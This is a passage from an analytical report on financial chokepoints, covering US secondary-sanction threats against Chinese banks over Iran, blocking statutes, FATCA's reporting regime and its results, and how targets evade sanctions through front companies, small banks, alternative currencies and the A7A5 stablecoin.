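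American officials have threatened Chinese banks without naming them. In April 2026 Bessent said two had received letters. He told reporters the Treasury was willing to impose secondary sanctions "if we can prove there is Iranian money flowing through your accounts", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026). An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin's Operation Epic Fury takes aim at banks handling Iranian money* called such letters the first step towards sanctions. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that in May OFAC warned foreign banks about small independent refineries in China that process Iranian crude.

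The August operation left Chinese banks alone, and Tang and Amiri (2026) described China as a possible major exception in *The U.S. declared an ‘onslaught’ on Iran. China’s banks got a pass*. Asked why he had announced more warnings than action, Bessent said he didn't want to "blow up the global financial system". Daniel Fried, a former senior American diplomat, found this revealing because he thought a crippling blow to Iran would probably require action against major Chinese firms and banks. Maia Nikoladze, who studies sanctions at the Atlantic Council, thought China might respond by restricting critical mineral exports. By December the Treasury had acted against what it called banking facilitators in Switzerland, Türkiye, the UAE, Russia and the Seychelles. Its list did not include China, although it had sanctioned many smaller Chinese companies.

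Peek is more optimistic that the threat can work. He points out that the laws on secondary sanctions were the same under Obama and Trump. Trump lacked the broad international support Obama had, yet he drove Iran's oil exports to a historic low. Peek thinks this was because foreign companies believed Trump would punish them whatever the diplomatic consequences. This is plausible, but Trump also demanded more. In May 2019 he withdrew the last exemptions for countries buying Iranian oil, whereas Obama had let buyers continue if they bought less. Peek thinks the US will probably need to make an example of someone in the current campaign.

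A large bank, like Harbour Bank in the earlier example, may still drop customers it knows to be Iranian, even if it thinks Washington will almost certainly not carry out the threat. Large Chinese banks have behaved roughly like this. Nozawa notes that Chinese banks stopped issuing dollar letters of credit to Russian companies soon after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, without waiting for the United States to sanction one of them.

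Finding disguised Iranian customers is a much larger burden for a bank than refusing open ones. Iranian oil money may arrive through a Hong Kong trading company with no visible link to Iran. Suppose access to dollars is worth $40 billion to a hypothetical Chinese bank, and investigating every such company and turning away the doubtful ones would cost it $2 billion. The bank would do so only if it saw more than a 5% chance of losing access otherwise, and a bank of its size has good reason to think the chance is lower. So the threat may keep big banks away from openly Iranian customers without making them look hard for disguised ones.

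Washington could threaten a milder penalty, such as a cap on certain transactions or a ban on one branch. Imposing it would do less harm to US interests, so the bank would have more reason to believe the threat. But the bank would also have less to lose. If Grand Canal Bank could lose at most $1 billion, even certain punishment would not persuade it to spend $2 billion on finding hidden customers.

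### Objections in law

China's foreign ministry called the April threat illegal because the UN Security Council had not authorised it, according to TRT World's *China decries US sanctions threat on its banks over Iran*. The EU also officially considers secondary sanctions contrary to international law, as Nozawa notes. The EU instead objects that the United States is trying to regulate trade between foreigners that it has no authority over.

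Defenders reply that the United States is only deciding who may use its banks. The Atlantic Council's *Secondary Sanctions' Implications and the Transatlantic Relationship* reports this argument without adopting it. International law gives the argument some support. In 1986 the International Court of Justice did not regard the American trade embargo against Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. If a state can refuse to trade with a country, it can presumably also refuse accounts to a foreign bank, unless a treaty says otherwise.

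But the Nicaraguan embargo restricted America's own trade, while secondary sanctions use access to the American market to stop other countries' trade. If a bank can't survive without dollars, threatening to cut off its access to them affects it much as a law would. The defenders' argument is strongest when the only penalty is losing an account. It is weaker when the Treasury freezes a foreign bank's property over a payment that was lawful where it took place, because the United States is then taking control of what belongs to the bank.

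The objectors have also moved closer to Washington's practice. In July 2025, in the same package that hit Nayara, the EU barred European companies from dealing with two small Chinese banks that it accused of helping Russia evade sanctions. The EU maintains that its rules are not extraterritorial because they bind only people and companies under its jurisdiction. But the American ban on correspondent accounts also formally binds only American banks, so this hardly distinguishes the EU's rules from it. China retaliated in August by barring its own companies from dealing with two Lithuanian banks, also without Security Council authorisation.

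### Laws that forbid compliance

Governments can also order their companies to ignore the American threat. The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids EU companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests. The EU updated the list in August 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal.

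A German case shows how hard it is to enforce such a law. In November 2018 Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of Bank Melli's Hamburg branch, and the bank sued. The Telekom group made about half its revenue in the United States, while the maximum German fine for breaking the blocking statute was €500,000. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the statute applied even though no American authority had ordered Telekom to comply with the sanctions. A company could still cancel a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggested that it was complying with US sanctions, it would have to prove another motive. The court also told German judges to weigh the company's likely losses before forcing it to keep the customer, and to consider whether the company had asked the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions.

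Most European companies pulled back from Iran without waiting for the courts. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project in 2018, and Siemens, Daimler and the shipping group Maersk wound down business or stopped taking new orders. EU trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Iran was also in recession, but a drop of three quarters in two years is strong evidence that the American threat influenced companies more than the European law did. By September 2026, the EU had officially signalled its support for the new campaign against Iran, according to Bessent, whom Orrick cites.

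China adopted its own blocking rules in January 2021. They let the commerce ministry forbid Chinese companies to comply with a foreign measure, and they let a company harmed by another's compliance sue for damages. These rules could in principle have more force than the European statute, because Chinese authorities license the country's banks and often own them, which gives them more ways to punish a bank than a €500,000 fine.

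Even so, banks on Chinese territory have been unwilling to defy the United States. In August 2020, the US government sanctioned Hong Kong's leader, Carrie Lam, and threatened banks that did significant business with her. That November she said on television that she had piles of cash at home because she had no bank account. The blocking rules did not yet exist, but the Chinese government strongly opposed the sanctions and owned several of the city's largest banks.

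China's May 2026 ban on complying with US sanctions against Chinese refineries was a better test, and financing still constrained the refineries. Regulators reportedly told the largest banks to pause new loans to them. If so, Beijing was publicly forbidding compliance while quietly protecting the banks that had the most to lose from defying the sanctions. This would make sense for China, because it could reject the American claim in law without testing whether Washington would cut off one of China's largest banks.

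## FATCA: making foreign banks report by taxing their US income

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) requires less of a foreign bank than secondary sanctions do. The bank only has to report its American customers to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to avoid losing 30% of certain US payments.

The United States taxes its citizens and residents on their worldwide income. A salary or the interest on a domestic savings account is hard to hide because the employer or bank reports it. Foreign banks had no such duty, so the IRS relied mostly on taxpayers to report their own foreign accounts. Since the 1970s, anyone with more than $10,000 in such accounts has had to file a yearly form, but people who had put money abroad to evade tax had an obvious reason not to file it.

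Under the Qualified Intermediary system, which began in 2001, a foreign bank could volunteer to report its American clients' income from US investments and, in return, keep its other customers' names confidential. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion under a Unilateral FATCA Regime* (Dharmapala 2016) describes gaps in the system. It did not cover income from outside the United States. An American could also set up a foreign company to hold the account, and the bank could treat the company as the owner. Relatively few banks joined, so an evader could choose one that hadn't.

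Tax treaties let the IRS ask about a particular person, but only if it already had evidence against them. In 2008, after a former UBS employee revealed that the Swiss bank was helping Americans evade tax, a federal judge allowed the IRS to demand information about the bank's American customers without naming them. But complying would have exposed UBS executives to criminal charges under Swiss secrecy law, and the US and Swiss governments eventually settled on 4,450 names out of 52,000.

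The case and an IRS amnesty led other people to declare their foreign accounts. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2018) used tax records to count US residents who filed the foreign account form for the first time. The number rose from about 40,000 a year to about 90,000 in 2009. Only about 15,000 of the 2009 filers had joined the amnesty. Many of the others had apparently begun to declare old accounts, hoping nobody would ask about earlier years.

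By one estimate, enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth $100 billion and raised tax revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year. The figure of 50,000 assumes that, without enforcement, disclosures in 2009 would have been similar to those in 2008. That seems reasonable, because disclosures rose most for large accounts and accounts in tax havens, with no comparable rise among Americans living abroad, who need foreign accounts for ordinary reasons. Still, $100 billion was only about a tenth of what Americans were thought to hold offshore.

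### What banks must report

FATCA covers banks, custodians, investment funds and some insurers and holding companies. Each must identify which of its customers are American and, for certain foreign companies, partnerships and trusts, any American who owns more than 10%. It can leave out individuals who hold less than $50,000 with it.

Every year the institution reports each customer's identity, taxpayer number and account balance, along with the interest, dividends, sale proceeds and other income the account received. The taxpayer has to declare the same kind of assets on the new Form 8938 or face a penalty of $10,000 that can grow to $60,000. The IRS can then compare the two reports.

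The 30% deduction applies to the whole payment, with no allowance for the bank's costs. The original law also covered the proceeds of selling US shares and bonds. In Dharmapala's example, an investor who buys an asset for $80 and sells it for $100 has $30 withheld on a gain of $20. The Treasury proposed dropping the deduction from sale proceeds in December 2018, just before it was due to start, and let payers rely on the proposal immediately. Investors whose country's tax treaty sets a lower rate can claim a refund, but the process is cumbersome.

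A bank that refuses to report can try to invest in the US through another institution. Suppose it sells its American shares and buys into a Luxembourg fund with 60% of its assets in the United States. When the fund pays the bank $500,000, the payment comes from Luxembourg, so no American company withholds tax from it. Orbitax describes a planned rule on "passthru payments" that would require participating institutions to withhold tax on such payments to banks that refuse to report and to customers who won't identify themselves. On a simple proportional calculation, $300,000 of the fund's payment would count as American, and the fund would withhold 30% of that, or $90,000.

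The Treasury has repeatedly postponed this rule. Under its 2018 proposal, the duty can't begin until two years after the Treasury publishes a final definition of these payments. It does not appear to have published one, so the gap remains open.

### Why a bank joins

A foreign bank can report, stop serving Americans, give up its US investments or accept the deduction (Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 2023, *The Offshore World According to FATCA*).

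Suppose a bank called Lakeside Bank receives $50 million a year in American dividends and interest, for itself and its customers. It makes $2 million a year from Americans who hide their accounts from the IRS and $1 million from those who declare them. Checking customers and sending reports would cost $3 million a year, and the bank expects all the clients with hidden accounts to leave if it reports.

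| Choice | What the bank loses | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report | $3 million in checks and reports, $2 million in profit from hidden clients | $5 million |
| Stop serving Americans | $2.5 million in checks, $3 million in profit from all American clients | $5.5 million |
| Give up US investments | Profit from customers who want to own American shares | $9 million |
| Refuse and accept the deduction | 30% of $50 million | $15 million |

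Lakeside Bank reports its American clients' accounts. Dropping those clients would save little because the bank would still have to check every customer to find out who was American.

A bank with only $10 million in US income, but otherwise like Lakeside, would refuse to join, because refusing would cost it $3 million and joining would cost $5 million. The break-even point is $16.7 million in US income, since 30% of that is $5 million. (A small bank would probably spend less on checks, which would lower the break-even point.) A bank like Lakeside that made $12 million from hidden Americans would also stay out, because reporting would cost it $15 million and giving up its US investments would cost $9 million. Banks like this, which earn a lot from hidden Americans, are the ones the IRS most wants reports from.

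FATCA's threat is more credible than a threat to cut off a large Chinese bank, because American payers deduct the 30% automatically and no official has to decide whether punishing a particular bank is worth the disruption. In the earlier comparison of a bank's expected loss with its profit from the target, the probability of punishment is therefore close to one.

Few other countries could copy the method. Dharmapala noted in 2016 that American shares made up about a third of the world's stock market value, so a bank could hardly offer its customers a global portfolio without them. If a small country made the same demand, foreign banks could avoid it by selling their assets there.

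Some institutions did lose money by staying out. American payers withheld over $4 billion from them for the years 2014 to 2022, according to *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026), a report by the IRS's official auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. At the 30% withholding rate, that implies payments of roughly $1.5 billion a year to these institutions. Some of them may have failed to prove their status rather than refused to take part.

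### Getting around bank secrecy

Many banks that wanted to join couldn't legally do so. According to International Tax Review's *US opens FATCA implementation to the world*, governments protested in 2010 that their privacy laws barred banks from reporting to a foreign tax authority. A Swiss or German bank might have had to choose between losing 30% of its American income and breaking the law at home.

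The United States solved this by negotiating with foreign governments. In February 2012 it announced a joint approach with France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and that July the Treasury published a model agreement. The agreements now follow two main models. Under Model 1, a country requires its banks to report American customers to its own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, the country directs its banks to report to the IRS themselves and removes the legal obstacles. The "reciprocal" version of Model 1 also commits the United States to sending some information back.

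The U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* lists 113 jurisdictions, of which 106 have signed agreements and seven, including China and Indonesia, have agreed in substance but not signed. Fourteen of the 113 use Model 2, including Japan, Hong Kong and Switzerland. Switzerland has signed an agreement to move to Model 1, but KPMG's *Switzerland* (2026) reports that the country has postponed the change until 2028.

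The agreements also took the choice away from banks that would have refused to report. Once a country has written the duty into its own law, a local bank with $10 million in US income can no longer choose to pay the deduction because it is cheaper than reporting. That choice now belongs to the government, which has to consider its whole financial sector, including the banks with the most to lose.

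Participation seems to have been almost universal. An early draft of *The Long Arm of the U.S. Tax Law* (Belnap, Thornock and Williams, 2018) matched financial firms from a commercial database with the IRS's list of registered institutions and found that only 18 of 5,488 had not registered. The matching was only a little more than half finished, so the exact rate may have changed. The study also found that tax havens reached agreements more quickly than other countries, probably because they had more American investment to protect.

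The same draft estimates that the agreements reduced the profits of deposit-taking institutions by 1.2% of assets, compared with other firms. That is more than half the sample's average profit of 2.2% of assets, which would be a very large cost for a reporting duty. Very low interest rates were also reducing bank profits in many countries in those years and may explain much of the fall.

### What Americans did with their money

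Researchers can't observe hidden money directly. De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020), in *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, looked for traces of "round-tripping", in which an American moves money to a tax haven and invests it back in the United States as if it belonged to a foreigner. They compared investment in American shares from havens with investment from other countries, before and after FATCA.

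Investment from havens fell by an average of between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion relative to other countries. This was a 21% decline between 2012 and 2015, according to *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, the EU Tax Observatory's summary of the study. De Simone and colleagues also found that havens' investments worldwide fell by between $56.6 billion and $78 billion.

The estimates require the assumption that FATCA did not affect foreigners. But during the same years, other governments were also pressuring havens and preparing their own exchange of bank data. Some of the money that left may therefore have belonged to Germans or Brazilians, which makes the larger figure particularly uncertain.

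D'avino (2023), in *Counteracting offshore tax evasion*, used unpublished data on deposits at American banks' foreign branches. Deposits fell at branches in tax havens, and fell more in havens with reciprocal agreements. Some of the money seems to have moved to branches in places without a reciprocal agreement. This is slightly puzzling if the depositors were American, because the IRS receives data about Americans under both reciprocal and nonreciprocal agreements. Perhaps many were foreigners who worried about what the United States would tell their own governments.

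The banks' reports show that Americans did not abandon tax havens. For 2018, about 45,000 institutions in 190 countries reported 4.6 million accounts holding about $4 trillion. In the 2023 study, Johannesen and colleagues found that almost half of that money was in havens, equal to about 10% of US GDP. An earlier estimate for 2007, based on less complete data, was 7% of GDP.

Much of this money is there legally. Partnerships own at least half of the wealth in havens, and many are probably investment funds that use places like the Cayman Islands to avoid regulation or reduce tax within the law. The typical reported account, by contrast, is fairly small, belongs directly to one person and is in a country that isn't a haven, often because the owner lives there or came from there.

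It is still unclear how much tax FATCA has raised. The study illustrates the possible gain by multiplying the wealth in havens by its rate of return, the tax rate and the change in the share of income that owners declare. At a 5% return, $1.9 trillion earns $95 billion a year. With a tax rate of 15% and a rise of 5 percentage points in the share declared, the gain is about $0.7 billion a year. With a tax rate of 25% and a rise of 35 points, it is $8.3 billion. Nobody has measured the change in the share declared, so we don't yet know which figure is closer.

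### How far the IRS uses the reports

Many of the reports are hard to use. Even after the IRS had matched some by name, 37% of the accounts for 2018, with about a quarter of the wealth, had no taxpayer number. About 45% showed no income. Nearly all the accounts without numbers came from Model 1 countries, where the IRS had promised not to penalise banks for missing numbers until the 2020 tax year. The IRS apparently accepted worse data in return for wider participation.

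A 2022 audit found that 56% of the banks' reports contained missing or invalid information, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS FATCA enforcement fell short, TIGTA says*. The IRS had sent 12 advisory letters to institutions that had not filed and had imposed no penalties. It did little more to enforce the rules against individuals. RSM's *Treasury report highlights FATCA failures* says about 330,000 taxpayers with enough foreign assets to have to file Form 8938 failed to do so between 2016 and 2019. The IRS had sent 835 letters for 2018.

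The 2026 audit looked at what happened to the people with the largest undeclared balances. The IRS had found 405 who appeared not to have complied in the tax years 2019 to 2021. It referred 164 for possible examination and examined 12. Five of those owed a total of $39.7 million in extra tax, and the IRS fined them $80,000. It sent letters to the 241 people it had not referred, of whom 34 corrected their returns and declared another $1.4 million in tax.

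TIGTA puts the 405 taxpayers' foreign balances at almost $6.2 trillion, but three taxpayers account for nearly $6 trillion of that. Their balances are probably errors, since banks reported only $4 trillion for all Americans in 2018. Other large balances may be wrong too, which would help explain why more than half of the examinations led to no change. TIGTA is right that the IRS followed up very little, but the scale of evasion is much less certain than the $6.2 trillion total suggests.

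The IRS had spent almost $683 million on FATCA by the end of the 2024 financial year. It told the auditors that FATCA is a source of data for the whole agency rather than a separate compliance programme, and that the reports also deter evasion. It couldn't provide figures to support either claim, and it rejected a recommendation to measure the programme's effect better. Penalties are a poor measure of deterrence because they don't count people who declare their accounts out of fear. But taxpayers may fear the IRS less if they learn how rarely it acts. Its division for large taxpayers also lost 742 revenue agents in the 2025 financial year.

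### What the United States gives in return

Other governments have the same problem with their own taxpayers. In 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the Common Reporting Standard, which borrowed much of FATCA's design. Under it, banks identify customers who live abroad for tax purposes, and governments exchange the data every year. More than 100 countries, including all the significant offshore financial centres, now do this, according to Naked Capitalism's *Evaluation of a new international policy instrument to curb offshore tax evasion* (2024).

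The United States has not joined the Common Reporting Standard. Under its reciprocal FATCA agreements, it reports some interest and dividends paid to foreigners, but not account balances or the names of people who hold accounts through companies. Dharmapala notes that the model agreement contains only a general commitment to the principle of fuller exchange and a hope for future legislation. The French tax authority can therefore expect to learn of a French investor's Swiss account, but probably not of an account in Miami that the same investor holds through a company.

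Dharmapala's theory suggests that FATCA could even increase evasion by foreigners. Suppose an investor in France owes €3,000 in tax on her investments. She could evade it by using an American bank and paying €200 a year to protect herself against exchange rate changes. She does so if she would pay less than €2,800 to avoid breaking the law.

FATCA then forces French banks to check all their customers, and they raise their fees by €50, while American banks have no such extra cost. Honest investment in France now costs €50 more, so the threshold rises to €2,850, and people whose reluctance is worth between €2,800 and €2,850 begin to evade. The effect in one country may be tiny, but Dharmapala argues that across all countries it could rival the American gain in compliance. This possibility is theoretical, and it disappears if American banks report as fully as foreign ones do.

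Some evidence suggests that money did move to the United States. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage found that the Common Reporting Standard reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centres by about 11.5%, and that the United States seemed to become a more attractive place to hide money. Tax Justice Network's *Redistributive hypocrisy* (2017) summarises a study that linked the American refusal to exchange data fully with an above-average inflow of foreign capital. In *Has FATCA succeeded in reducing tax evasion through foreign accounts?* (2023), De Simone and Stomberg also found signs of foreigners using the United States as a tax haven, although they call their analysis exploratory.

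*The Big Bang* (2019), by contrast, estimated that household assets in havens were 67% lower than they would have been without automatic exchange, and found no offsetting shift to the United States. The 67% covers only assets that people held in their own names, which are the easiest for a bank to recognise, so it doesn't contradict the smaller fall in all deposits. The disagreement about the United States is harder to resolve, because foreigners have many honest reasons to invest there and the totals don't show who is evading tax.

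### Assets and people the law missed

FATCA covers financial accounts, so an American can avoid it by buying other assets, such as houses or art. De Simone and colleagues found that after FATCA, house prices rose sharply in countries that let foreigners buy freely, compared with countries that restricted foreign buyers. Art imports also grew in Geneva, which has a large tax-free warehouse, relative to Swiss cantons without one. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't identify the buyers.

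Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, use British land records that identify properties owned by companies in tax havens. They estimate that roughly a quarter of the money that left havens because of the Common Reporting Standard went into property.

FATCA also caused problems for ordinary Americans abroad. A small-town bank with only a handful of American customers may decide that serving them isn't worth the trouble. The *Fact Sheet* from the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, argues that account closures were an early problem that had largely passed by 2017. But in 2019 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that some Americans still couldn't get services from foreign banks. The problem therefore lasted longer than the coalition suggested, but its size is unknown because neither source counts how many people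 banks turned away. GAO also found that almost 75% of the taxpayers who reported foreign assets to the IRS had to report them separately to another part of the Treasury.

More than six times as many Americans gave up their citizenship in 2015 as in 2006. FATCA probably contributed, though the totals can't show how many people renounced because of it.

### Reporting compared with refusal

Reporting usually costs a bank less than refusing, and governments also accept reporting more easily. EU countries signed FATCA agreements while keeping their blocking statute against some American sanctions. They wanted bank data themselves, and later used a similar system to collect it about their own taxpayers.

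Mistakes also do less harm. Someone a bank wrongly reports as American may have to send the IRS some documents, but doesn't lose the account, as Doris Au did in Hong Kong. An enforcer can therefore demand reports on millions of customers, most of them honest, even though it could hardly demand that banks drop them all.

But the customer loses nothing until the enforcer acts on the report. Under FATCA, the IRS has to match the report to a taxpayer, find the undeclared income and collect the tax. Reporting therefore leaves the enforcer with much of the work that banks would do if they had to refuse service instead, and the audits suggest that the IRS has not had the staff or data to do it.

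Reporting delays matter less for tax enforcement than for most sanctions. Banks' first reports under FATCA covered 2014 and were due at the end of March 2015. The IRS can still collect from a taxpayer years later, but a yearly report would arrive too late to stop a payment for weapons parts.

The IRS can also tax, fine and prosecute the Americans it is looking for, but it lacked information about their accounts. By contrast, if Washington learns that an Iranian front company has money in Dubai, it still can't take the money or punish the owners in Tehran, and has to use persuasion or threats to get the bank or the UAE government to act. Identity checks on cloud customers would have the same limit when the customer is abroad.

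## How targets get around financial chokepoints

A target can hide its identity, because a bank can report or refuse a customer only if it knows who the customer is. Much of Iran's oil money moves in the names of trading companies in Hong Kong and Dubai, and American banks often handle it without recognising it as Iranian. A target can also use a bank that has little to lose by serving it, or pay through a system that the enforcer doesn't control. Each method makes a different one of the six conditions fail.

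| Route | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| Using front companies | Ability to recognise the target |
| Using a bank with little dollar business | Incentive to comply |
| Paying in another currency or through another network | Lack of substitutes, and often reach over the intermediary |
| Replacing a closed firm with a new one within weeks | Speed of effect |
| Producing the goods at home, or doing without | Need |

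In a 2024 essay on how states respond to economic coercion, Ruggi calls smuggling the "default" response to a chokepoint. He also cites evidence that medium-sized economies are best placed to evade sanctions.

### Front companies

FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) estimated that about $9 billion of suspected Iranian money passed through correspondent accounts at US banks in 2024. FinCEN used American financial institutions' reports of suspicious payments and data on the correspondent accounts of certain foreign institutions. It counted only payments of at least $500,000 whose link to Iran it could corroborate, which left 2,027 payments averaging about $4.4 million.

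FinCEN's $9 billion figure leaves out smaller payments and any that nobody reported, so it doesn't cover everything Iran moved. But it may also include lawful business and payments that never went through, and it can count the same money more than once as it passes between companies. Iran earned about $40 billion from oil in 2024, so much of that money must have either escaped notice or never passed through a US bank, and we can't tell which from FinCEN's data.

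More than half of the $9 billion involved likely shell companies, meaning companies with no visible business. These companies sent about $4.2 billion, mostly from accounts that Hong Kong companies held at banks in mainland China. About 82% of that money went to other likely shell companies. Dubai was the main destination.

Checking names against a sanctions list would have missed many of these payments. Between January and November 2024, for example, the Singapore subsidiary of a British oil company sent nearly $500 million to a UAE company that OFAC only later identified as an Iranian front.

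The banks often noticed something, since FinCEN built its dataset largely from their reports, but a report doesn't stop a payment. FinCEN also counted reports from as late as July 2025, a month after it issued an advisory on Iranian front companies, so some banks may have recognised the payments only in hindsight.

A group of 166 companies accounted for 95% of the activity, an average of roughly $52 million each. An enforcer that could identify those companies in time would stop most of the flow. But they are cheap to replace. If a new front company cost $20,000 to set up and moved $52 million before OFAC listed it, setting it up would cost about 0.04% of the money it moved.

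Regulators can write a rule that covers replacement companies in advance. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending its ban on Huione Group, a Cambodian group it accused of laundering money from online scams and cyber thefts, to a company called H-Pay Service and "any successor entity". FinCEN would not have to start again each time a new company appeared, but American banks would still have to work out which new companies were successors.

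### Banks with little to lose

Bank of Kunlun, which China's state oil company CNPC controls, is the best-known real counterpart of the invented Valley Bank. The Treasury barred Kunlun from US accounts in July 2012, accusing it of holding accounts and making payments for at least six sanctioned Iranian banks. Kunlun continued anyway and became the main channel for Chinese payments for Iranian oil. Chinese buyers could pay yuan into Iranian accounts there, and Iran could spend the yuan on Chinese goods, so the money never had to leave China.

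Kunlun had already lost its American accounts under the ban, so the Treasury could no longer threaten to close them. But the Treasury could still put Kunlun, or even its parent company, CNPC, on its main sanctions list, and CNPC had oil projects and investors around the world. In late 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, Kunlun reportedly told customers that it would limit its Iranian business to trade that US sanctions allowed.

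When a bank has already lost its access to dollars, as VTB had, the enforcer can only threaten the other banks that still deal with it.

Small regional banks fall between Kunlun and the large Chinese banks. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned two Chinese banks, Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Heilongjiang Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank. Both are near the Russian border and presumably do little business in Europe. A government can let banks like these handle sanctioned trade while its largest banks avoid it and keep their dollar accounts. This can happen without a deliberate plan, because the banks with the least to lose are the most willing to take the business.

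A small bank can't handle the payments for a large country's trade. It has limited capital and few foreign partners, and other banks may refuse payments that come from it. The target also becomes dependent on a few willing banks, which can fail or stop taking its payments. When Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank stopped its Russian settlements in early 2024, the Russian importers who relied on it had to find another bank quickly.

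### Trade in other currencies

If a Russian company pays a Chinese supplier in yuan, no American bank has to clear the payment. Russia and China now settle between 90% and 99% of their trade in roubles and yuan, according to *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting*, an essay in Georgetown University's security studies journal.

Switching away from the dollar removes the jurisdiction that comes with using it, but not the threat of secondary sanctions. Most Russian trade with China was already in the two countries' own currencies when Chinese banks began delaying and refusing payments in early 2024. Those banks were protecting their dollar business with other customers, so changing the currency of the Russian payments didn't reassure them.

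China has also built its own clearing system, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which began operating in 2015. It settles yuan payments between banks, much as CHIPS settles dollar payments in New York. *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* reports that the number of CIPS transactions tripled between 2020 and 2024, and volume grew by 43% in 2024. That year's total was about 175 trillion yuan, or $24 trillion.

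China's CIPS handles $24 trillion a year, or roughly $100 billion per working day. The US system CHIPS was already clearing about sixteen times that daily amount in 2014. Many banks also still use SWIFT to send the instructions for yuan payments, so Western governments may still be able to see payments made through CIPS. Russia has its own messaging system, SPFS, but much of its traffic is domestic.

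A currency also has to be useful to whoever receives it. In May 2023 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia had billions of rupees in Indian banks that it couldn't use. India was buying far more from Russia than it sold there, and Russia could hardly spend the rupees anywhere else. Yuan are easier to spend because China makes more of what Russia wants, but China's capital controls limit what foreigners can do with them. Russia has also become dependent on Beijing instead of Washington. Ruggi points out that any move to another country's network carries this risk.

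### Europe's attempt to trade without dollars

In January 2019, after the United States had left the Iran nuclear deal, France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges. It was meant to keep trade with Iran going without moving money across borders.

Suppose a French company sells €100,000 of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and a German company buys €100,000 of pistachios from an Iranian grower. INSTEX could arrange for the German company to pay the French one, and a partner institution in Iran could arrange for the hospital to pay the grower, so no money would cross the Iranian border.

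INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods in March 2020. Its ten shareholder governments closed it in March 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking its use.

INSTEX's design was a more basic problem than any obstruction by Iran, because Europeans bought little else from Iran once they had stopped buying its oil. In 2019 the EU imported about €0.7 billion of goods from Iran and exported about €4.4 billion. Even if INSTEX had matched every import with an export, it would have covered only about a sixth of the exports.

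INSTEX did nothing to reduce the threat of US sanctions, which had already made companies like Total and Siemens pull back from Iran. It therefore began with food and medicine, which US law already largely allowed.

### Garantex and A7A5

Russian traders have tried cryptocurrency, partly because of earlier enforcement. *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia’s War Machine*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, links the growing use of stablecoins in Russian trade to banks' fear of secondary sanctions.

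Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, operated for almost three years after OFAC sanctioned it in April 2022. It closed in March 2025, when American, German and Finnish authorities seized its website and servers. A new exchange called Grinex, registered in Kyrgyzstan, took over some of its business. US officials believe Garantex staff set up Grinex, according to Orda.kz's summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

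Grinex traded A7A5, a stablecoin worth one rouble. A Kyrgyz company issues it against rouble deposits at the Russian state bank PSB. The token is part of A7, a payment network that PSB and the fugitive Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor created in late 2024. The United States sanctioned Grinex, the issuer and several A7 companies in August 2025. The next day, according to Orda.kz, someone deleted nearly 80% of all A7A5 tokens and recreated them in another wallet, which hid their connection to Grinex.

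It is hard to say how much trade A7A5 has carried. Bloomberg Law's *Russia-Linked Stablecoin’s Transactions Top $100 Billion in Year* (2026) cited the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic's count of over $100 billion in transactions by January 2026. But daily volume had already fallen from a peak of over $1.5 billion to about $500 million. In mid-April, hackers stole about $14 million from Grinex, which suspended operations. By late July, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026) was reporting a 96% fall in A7A5 trading.

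Two weeks later PSB's chief executive, Pyotr Fradkov, put the token's turnover since launch at nearly $140 billion, according to Reuters' *Rouble-backed A7A5 stablecoin turnover nears $140 billion from launch, says PSB head*. His figure is a running total, so it is compatible with Elliptic's view that sanctions had nearly choked the token, although Staunstrup (2026), in *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna*, thought they couldn't both be right. At $500 million a day, a total of $100 billion in late January would have reached $140 billion by mid-April, just as Grinex closed. FinCEN counted more, at least $179.1 billion through June, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026), so the methods evidently differ.

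All these totals count transfers, and the same operator can move tokens between its own wallets. *What the A7A5 stablecoin did after Grinex collapsed* (Smart, Curtis and Gorbach, 2026) found that four wallets held about 99% of the supply, worth around $470 million. It estimated genuine use at only about $6 million a month, most of which followed the daily pattern of activity in Moscow rather than East Asia. That timing fits poorly with A7's claim that 90% of its payments are with Asian countries, although those customers may use other parts of the network.

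Smart and colleagues work for Crystal Intelligence, which sells tools for tracing such tokens, and their figures are not entirely consistent. They put genuine activity at $18 million but also at 19% of the total, which would be hundreds of millions, since a few billion dollars moved in the previous three months. This casts doubt on the exact level of genuine activity but not on the fall since April.

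The sanctions probably explain only part of the collapse. Daily volume declined after they were imposed, and they may have caused much of that decline, but the sharpest fall followed the theft. The token had its own chokepoint, because Grinex was one of the few places where holders could exchange A7A5 for roubles.

The A7A5 token also led its users back to the dollar. *Episode 4*, a RUSI podcast about the token, describes it as a bridge from roubles to USDT, the largest dollar stablecoin, which its issuer can freeze.

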